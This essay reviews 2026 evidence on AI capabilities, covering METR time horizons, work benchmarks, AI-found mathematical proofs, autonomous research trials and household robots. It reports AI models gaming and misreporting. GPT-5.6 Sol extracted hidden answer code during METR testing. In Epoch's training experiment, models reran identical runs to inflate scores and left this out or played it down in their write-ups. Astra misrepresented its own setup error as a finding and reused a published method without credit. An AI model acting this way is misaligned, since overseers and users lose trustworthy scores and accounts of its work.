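Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures, using the logarithm of task length. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

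1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. For a chance of 80%, (*t* / *h*)^*b* has to be 1/4, so the 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*b*).

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures make *b* about 0.8. The same curve gives GPT-5 an 87% chance on a 14-minute task and a 13% chance on a 23-hour one. Few employers would accept one failure in five on 25-minute jobs, but extending the curve to 99% reliability shortens the horizon to roughly half a minute. That figure is only a rough guide. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

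### From two seconds to a working week

The table shows how METR's estimates have grown. The two oldest estimates come from emptysqua.re's review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and the Claude Opus estimates come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR changed its tasks and methods over time, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
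|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The figure for Astra comes from METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* and adds that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year.

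Huxiu's much lower figures for Astra, 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, probably belong to another model. Huxiu published them a week after Astra's release, and a METR evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. The 12-hour figure also matches METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

None of the recent estimates is precise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Part of the problem is that METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but Faisal reports that the human times for those are also mostly estimates.

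The choice of statistical method matters more as models become too capable for the test tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the estimates of how long the tasks take people were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Astra's estimated horizon of one working week could therefore really be two working days or more than two working weeks, though it is almost certainly much longer than GPT-5's couple of hours.

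Equal steps on this scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the models, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is also rather fragile, because a slightly weaker model could have had a far shorter one.

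Cheating is a newer difficulty. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. Cheating should surely count as failure when measuring how far anyone can trust the model with a job, even though finding the hidden code takes skill.

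### What the 80% horizon adds

Suppose a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. This is how the ten-step job described earlier works, with its 95% chance of success at each step. If the 50% horizon is *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* would be

0.5^(*t* / *h*)

The 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which this equals 0.8. Taking logarithms gives *t* / *h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes.

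Seventy minutes is 0.10 of 12 hours, and the ratio for GPT-5 is 0.18. Both are well below the 0.32 that a constant failure rate would give, so these models fail short tasks more often, and long tasks less often, than a constant rate would predict.

The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. For example, a model might never fail at half of all tasks but have a 35% chance of going wrong in each hour of work on the other half. It would then succeed at about 80% of 70-minute tasks (all of the first half and about 60% of the second) and about 50% of 12-hour tasks (all of the first half and almost none of the second), which matches Huxiu's two figures. A model that makes most of its mistakes near the start of a job, for instance by misreading the instructions, would also have a low ratio.

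METR's results for GPT-5 support the first explanation. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This limits how much a user can gain by trying again. GPT-5 would not have completed much more than two thirds of those tasks, however many attempts it made. If its failures were purely random, four attempts at a task with a 50% chance of success would produce at least one good result 94% of the time. A person or program would also have to recognise which attempt had succeeded. A list of the jobs a model does reliably would be more useful than its time horizon for deciding what to give it.

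### Tests of office work

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on work that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%.

This does not mean that the models could take over 65% of the work, since an employee would have to find and fix the faults in every piece. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given plenty of examples, Fable 5.1 included too much information, whereas Epoch's designer drew a clean, simple chart. The models did better at programming and data analysis. Epoch had already dropped making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates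 that step. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in a later test, including those two, met the standard for employees.

Larger tests cover more kinds of work but are often harder to interpret. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well an agent operates a computer. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its simulated time per task fell from roughly 75 minutes to roughly 40. An employer can't tell from these results how Astra compares with a clerk, because 72.6% would be poor if clerks got nearly everything right and excellent if they got 60%. The AGI Society also lists OpenAI's figures of 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, which covers a wide range of occupations, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of business tasks.

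In GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work, professionals judge whether a model's finished work or a human expert's is better, without knowing who made which. The test mostly covers single pieces of work with clear instructions.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client would accept an AI's work on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 at 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard, and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reported in July, before Astra, that popular models scored below 25% in a University of California, Berkeley, test of job tasks from more than 50 industries.

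In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue that GDPval and Agents' Last Exam choose the wrong fields. Both try to represent the whole economy, whereas Kan and colleagues want to test the work for which the best models are worth their price. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. That is sensible for a company deciding which model to buy, but the omitted fields matter just as much for judging how general a system is.

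Some tests now simulate a whole working day. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes one in which an agent must handle changing responsibilities for nine simulated hours while following an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. These scores vary much more than scores on most tests of single tasks.

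A real shop in San Francisco did worse under an AI manager. It lost $62,000 in its first four months, according to Huxiu, which attributes the loss to poor judgement. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave without accounting for the consequences. Many new shops lose money at first, so the loss proves little without a similar shop run by a human for comparison. The unpaid rent is better evidence of unreliability, because paying it requires only keeping track of an obligation from month to month, not business skill.

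### Why a huge rewrite can be easier than a chart

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described using Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Claude translated roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. That is nearly 49,000 lines a day, far more than any engineer could write or even read carefully.

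A rewrite of this kind suits AI unusually well. The old program specifies almost completely what the new one should do, so the agent can check how a function should behave by running the old version. Automatic tests can then compare the two versions' results thousands of times. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a program a computer can run, also rejects many kinds of faulty code before the tests start.

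The work also divides easily. Agents can translate many files at once, and a mistake in one need not affect the others. Much of the rewrite would count as many shorter tasks under METR's rule about the thousand maths problems. The rest, fitting the pieces together and tracking down faults that involve several of them, is closer to a single long task. The Bun rewrite is therefore good evidence that AI can do a very large amount of programming with little help, but weaker evidence that it can pursue one difficult task for months.

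Epoch's chart had none of these advantages. No program can tell whether a chart is cluttered, and the examples of Epoch's style showed what the designers liked but gave no rule for it. A person would need perhaps an hour to make the chart and years to do the rewrite. Human working time is therefore a poor guide to how hard tasks are for AI when they differ so much in how the results can be checked.

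Developers also need automatic checking to train models. In reinforcement learning, a program can score millions of a model's attempts at coding problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that this training is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Models are still weak at METR's new tasks that call for judgement, including some from open-ended research.

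### Jobs are messier than tests

METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. They come with complete instructions, and a program marks the result. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. Yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers.

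Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds figures from inside two AI companies. On real research work, the 80% horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of this gap may come from how the human times were measured. METR's times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An engineer who has worked on the code for years might need 16 minutes for a repair that would take the contractor all afternoon. If the companies' figures refer to their own experienced staff, the same model would have a much shorter horizon on the same work. But this can hardly explain the whole gap, since OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original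 tasks, which are easier to check.

A more hopeful reply is that AI may be improving at messy work in the same way, but from a lower starting point. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth from different starting points in other kinds of task, including using a computer and driving a car. Naam's figures are evidence against this, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, though, and the kinds of work that employees give a model probably change as it improves.

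Even an AI that could work alone for a very long time on every kind of computer task could not fully do most jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but under a definition limited to intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. Mollick notes that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs. A nurse or a site manager may spend an hour a day at a screen and the rest with patients or builders.

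### People fail too

Most of these comparisons use human work as the standard, but the people METR hired often failed. METR defines a task's length as the average time of those who succeeded, so failed attempts don't count. If the people who gave up would have taken longer, the task was harder than its length suggests. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

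*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares the models directly with METR's human testers. If only 40% of skilled people completed a two-day task, a model that completed it half the time would be better than most of them, even though a 50% failure rate makes it sound useless.

However, people are probably more reliable at work than the human failure rates suggest. METR's testers were new to the project and had to stop after eight hours. An employee with a difficult task can usually ask a colleague for help or continue the next day.

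People and models also failed in different ways. According to emptysqua.re's review, some people gave up or ran out of time, and others submitted wrong answers. The models had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers. A manager can reassign a job when a worker says it is too difficult, but may not learn about a wrong answer until after a customer has found it.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

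The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures one form of this problem with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), it reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

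These rates measure how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. If two models each knew the answers to 60 questions out of 100, the one with a rate of 59% would guess wrongly on about 24 of the other 40, so 28% of the answers it gave would be false. The one with a rate of 4% would guess wrongly on one or two, and fewer than 3% of its answers would be false. The rate also has to be read together with the number of correct answers, because a model that refused to answer anything would get the best possible rate, 0%.

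Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess, which suggests that guessing is avoidable. Developers can evidently reduce it a great deal, though models that guess less may also give fewer correct answers.

A wrong guess does more harm in a long job than in a quiz, because later steps depend on it. When Epoch asked Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

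Sometimes the best way to avoid this is to ask for help. Huxiu describes a comparison from OpenAI's launch of Astra. The task was to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The previous model worked silently for 13 minutes 15 seconds and delivered a finished site, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. The previous model did better if independence is measured crudely, by time spent working alone, but it built the site without knowing the most important fact about it. OpenAI chose this example, so it shows that Astra can ask a sensible question but not how often it does.

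## Can AI choose its own problems and find new ideas?

By December 2026, AI had settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics, and for some problems a model had supplied the main new idea. But people had chosen nearly all of these problems. In the few careful experiments on open-ended research, models showed poor judgement about which ideas to pursue and when to give them up.

A researcher has to decide which problem is worth solving, find a new method if the known ones fail, and carry the work through to an answer. A system can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it could be superhuman at answering questions but poor at judging which ones are worth asking.

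### Problems with checkable answers

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. It is the claim that the zeros of a certain function (the inputs for which its value is 0) all lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood set. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had verified every step.

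In September, an internal OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Williams notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the same problem on the day of the Riemann announcement.

AI is also very good at calculations in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists that would each typically take a world expert a day or less. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, at an average cost of about $2.33. Without access to the web it still answered 46, so it must have memorised a good deal of the physics literature. The specialists at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

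Most of these were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist uses known techniques to extend an existing result. One was to adapt a published calculation about five-dimensional spacetime to four dimensions, which took one of the researchers who did the original calculation about a day. The only problem Astra missed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and no other model solved it either.

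The mathematical and physical problems all had precise statements and answers that someone could check, often because people had reworked them. One physicist wanted to know the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a solid. Chandra and colleagues added the particle's mass, speed and other values so that the answer became a number that a program could compare with the correct one. Similarly, Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem someone typed in, but experts still have to check that this theorem is the one they meant (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

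### New methods in mathematics

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is surprisingly weak evidence that AI can find new ideas, because nobody has understood the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). A problem that has defeated mathematicians for 167 years presumably needs a new idea, and the proof may contain a beautiful one, but the model may instead have succeeded by doing an enormous amount of fairly routine work.

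It is also unclear how much of the proof was Claude's. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that Alpöge contributed more at the start.

De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should give people insight, so an argument nobody can follow shouldn't be called one. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for. But the hypothesis is still proved even if nobody can follow the argument, and their view has little bearing on the ability of the system that found it.

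Results that people have understood are better evidence of originality. The clearest case is an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. If a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link, the minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. Computer scientists had long had a method that takes time proportional to the number of possible links, but it relies on random choices, and for decades nobody had found an equally fast method without them. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gave one on 23 November. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and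 clarify.

Other papers from the same month describe a more even division of labour. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) is about routing a network's traffic along a tree without overloading any link. The authors had been discussing the problem with a colleague for a couple of years before Claude Opus 5.5 discovered the first version of the algorithm, and the authors then replaced parts of it with something simpler. For *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), the authors developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussions with Astra, so it would be hard to say who came up with them.

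A model's idea can also look unlike a human one. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent years trying to prove it. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without AI help, but said the proof rests on "a completely new bizarre code" (a scheme for encoding information) and called it "alien craziness". This was a first reaction, sent on the night of the release, but few people are better placed to recognise a familiar construction.

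Mathematicians have also analyzed an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. One of them called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### Inventing a training method

Models have done much worse at inventing new methods in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the researchers' paper.

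Each model's result was the share of the human method's gain that its own method achieved. If the human method raised a score from 50 to 60 and a model's method raised it to 51.5, the model would get 15%. A generous assessment gave Sol 35%, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times. Even this small gain seems to have come from methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

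Fable 5 may be capable of more than this, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). No such explanation is available for Sol.

Both models also overstated their success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this makes a useless method look good. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the true level. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its own reruns.

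A lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation, because the models also had trouble making a good idea work. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried the method and dropped it after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original.

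AI models do better when feedback is quick and reliable. One contest is to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced a technique that beat the record by 7.6%, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly just shortened the training schedule. The test ran each solution 200 times, which reduces the effect of luck on the average by a factor of about 14 (the square root of 200). Doing this with a large model would be too expensive. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models at a similar contest, and the company is not convinced that methods found this way would be useful in real training.

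### Two rejected papers

Unlike Epoch's experiment, a test by Kirgis and colleagues gave the models no score to aim at. They took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and computing time for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a submission to a leading conference. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

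The agents did all the engineering without help, including literature searches, hundreds of experiments and repairs to faulty machines. The human authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.

The next stage went wrong. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, after small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left, it began to argue that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap". The other agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five.

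The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents gave all the comments about equal weight, and added caveats when they should have started again. This seems more a failure of judgement than of imagination. Kirgis and colleagues blame a lack of both, though they disagree about the root cause.

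Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative claim. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same faults. Both models are older than Astra, so newer ones may do better.

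### Who chose the problem?

In both experiments, people supplied the question. They also posed the problems behind the best-known mathematical results of 2026.

| Problem | Who posed it | Where the solution came from |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | Levent Alpöge and Claude |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Subhash Khot | OpenAI's AI |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, 2009 | An AI research system |
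| Fast minimum spanning trees without randomness | Computer scientists, decades ago | Mainly GPT-6.2 Astra |

Posing a good problem can be a large part of the achievement. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, he and Ambainis cared about their conjecture because they had proved that, if it was true, quantum computers could not have a very large advantage on yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. They had this reason for wanting a proof 17 years before AI found one.

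On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same conjecture by Leslie Valiant, about how hard it is to calculate a quantity called the permanent. This overlap is much easier to explain if both companies were working through famous problems than if their models were choosing problems freely.

Chandra and colleagues think current agents have poor "taste" in problems. When asked to suggest new ones, the agents concentrate on details that a physicist would find dull. They are also bad at changing direction, whereas a good researcher who finds a problem too hard will look for an easier one that is still interesting. These impressions come from experience and conversation, and Chandra and colleagues say others may have found differently.

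At least one example suggests that AI can choose its own problems. In August, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but along the way it raised the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). A good mathematician faced with an impossible problem does much the same, making progress on an easier related question. However, this easier question was already well known, so Claude did not have to work out for itself that it was interesting.

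Larger groups of agents don't obviously solve the problem. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports on 900 agents organised into 35 laboratories. Their research was rigorous but less novel than human work, and it still needed human guidance.

Poor choices are especially harmful in fields where results can't be checked quickly. In November, a Stanford physicist published a proposed quantum theory of gravity and credited Astra in the acknowledgements. In *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, Oppenheim (2026) objects that the theory uses a framework whose original version stalled in the 1980s, and that it solves none of the big problems from that time. The paper is not a fair test of what Astra would choose, because a human wrote it, but it does show that help with calculations is not enough to make up for a doubtful starting point.

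### Whose idea was it?

Credit can be very hard to assign even when a discovery is real. Suppose a company's agents search public DNA databases and find a new enzyme system. A university team then objects that it had already found it and discussed its unpublished work with the company's model.

Two groups searching the same public databases could easily find the same thing, so the overlap would prove little. How much people guided the agents matters more for judging originality. If people told the agents which kinds of gene to look for and which results looked promising, those people made the most important choices themselves. A full record of the instructions would largely settle whether they did.

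De Toffoli and Duede write that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof led to a dispute about how much mathematicians and AI had each contributed. Rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Mathematicians had also long worked on the problem. Quanta Magazine recounts that in 2013 Hou and Luo used computer simulations to look for a situation in which a related set of fluid equations breaks down.

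### Does AI lack a creative spark?

To test Goertzel's complaint to Musser that Astra lacks a creative spark, one first has to decide what a spark would look like.

Good evidence that AI can find a new method would be an idea that specialists had looked for and missed, that neither the training data nor the users supplied, and that people understand well enough to recognise as new. The spanning-tree algorithm comes close to meeting all these conditions. Many able people had worked on the problem for decades, and three experts who understood the solution credited the model with its main ideas, which researchers seldom do lightly. The strange code in the Unique Games proof is further evidence. By the end of November, Goertzel's remark was wrong as a general claim about AI, though it may have fairly described his own sessions with Astra.

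Some of these ideas may only recombine known techniques, but the same is true of much admired human mathematics. A better test is whether other researchers go on to use the ideas for different problems, and it is too early to know.

Showing that AI can choose good problems would require different evidence. Researchers could ask a model for questions in some field and mix them with questions from human specialists. Other specialists, not knowing who wrote each question, could then pick the ones they would spend a year on. A few years later, the researchers could check which questions had led to useful results. No evidence from 2026 comes close to this, so Goertzel could still be right about this part of creativity.

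An AI can match a well-educated adult without posing a question that occupies mathematicians for decades, since very few people ever do. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues found are more relevant to AGI, because most jobs require people to notice which of twenty criticisms is the serious one and to start again while there is still time.

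## Does general intelligence require skill in the physical world?

In 2026, while AI was settling famous open problems in mathematics, the best household robots failed at about half of the chores in two leading tests. Many definitions of AGI cover only mental work and so leave chores out. But the robots lack some of the mental ability that chores require, since people can do much more with the same machines by remote control.

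### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, when computers could already play good checkers, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to give a computer an adult's performance on intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible" to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

The usual explanation is evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Walking feels effortless because it has been refined over that long history. Marvin Minsky added that people are least aware of what their minds do best, which makes such skills very hard to write down as rules.

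Today's robots learn from examples rather than hand-written rules, but examples of movement are scarce. People have written trillions of words, whereas hardly anyone records the angles of their joints as they move. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) trained its robot model on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. A person awake for 16 hours a day reaches that total at about seventeen, while a language model is trained on far more text than any person could read. *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, is spending a billion dollars over a year to pay people to film themselves doing chores.

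Videos don't record the forces involved in handling objects. A steel egg and a real one can look identical, but a robot has to grip them differently, and a person opening a bottle feels resistance from the cap that a video doesn't capture. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals needed to control force. Simulators can calculate forces, but friction and soft materials are hard to model accurately. Robots often avoid the problem by moving slowly, which keeps the forces small.

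Mistakes also have worse consequences in the physical world. A language model can give a million wrong answers in training without breaking anything. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when general-purpose AI models controlled real robots, unsafe movements damaged the equipment.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox, although people use it to predict that AI will automate scientific research before it can fold clothes. The objection is fair, because the standard examples are memorable for being surprising, and a proper test would need a list of tasks that someone drew up without knowing how machines do on them. Recognising faces used to be a standard example of a skill that is easy for people and hard for computers, but phones now do it. The paradox describes handling objects quite well, but it doesn't hold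 for every skill that people find easy.

### From camera images to movement

Most current robot models are vision-language-action models, a type that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Developers start with a network that already handles pictures and text, then train it to produce movements. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, describe one that works as follows:

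1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists supply three pictures, and the network turns each into 256 tokens.
2. The robot's sensors report its current position as 21 numbers.
3. The main network combines all this with the task. Most such models read a written instruction, but this one receives a code for one of 100 tasks.
4. A smaller network produces the next 30 movements together. Each consists of 21 numbers: three for the wheeled base, two for the torso, seven for each arm and one for each gripper.
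5. The robot carries out some of these movements, takes new pictures and repeats the cycle.

The smaller network learns by removing noise. Training takes a movement *a* from a human demonstration and a random movement *ε*, and mixes them:

*x* = *tε* + (1 − *t*)*a*

The network receives the mixture *x*, the mixing proportion *t* and the camera data, and has to predict *ε* − *a*, the random movement minus the demonstrated one. Suppose the demonstrated elbow angle is 10° and the random one is 50°. With *t* at 0.5, the mixture is 30° and the correct prediction is 40°. In use, the network starts from a random movement and subtracts a fraction of its prediction at each of a few steps, so from 50° it should arrive near 10°.

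This indirect method helps when there are several good ways to move. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average movement would hit the cup. Starting from different random movements lets a network settle on one side or the other.

The demonstrations usually come from people who operate the robot by remote control. These demonstrations seldom include mistakes, so a robot that copies them doesn't learn how to recover. Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many attempts. Training on corrections can help a lot. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot making filter coffee recovered from 14% of its failures at one step and 8% at another when it simply tried again. A small additional network that took into account what had just happened raised these figures to 94% and 82%.

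Walking depends more on simulation, where a network learns to control a simulated body through many trials of reinforcement learning. This has made humanoid robots far steadier, but not dependable everywhere. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, answered "Not reliably" when Quanta Magazine asked in early 2026 whether the robot could manage any stairs or doorway.

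### Household tasks in simulation

Stanford's BEHAVIOR Challenge tests robots on complete household tasks in simulated homes, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. The tasks in the 2025 contest took 6.6 minutes on average, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025). That year's winner completed 12.4% of its attempts in the official test. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner completed 48.2%.

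The 2026 contest had 100 tasks instead of 50 and allowed less time for each, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the improvement is real, since the second-place team, He and colleagues, measured 38.1% for their own system on the 50 older tasks, against 11.2% for the 2025 winner in a similar test.

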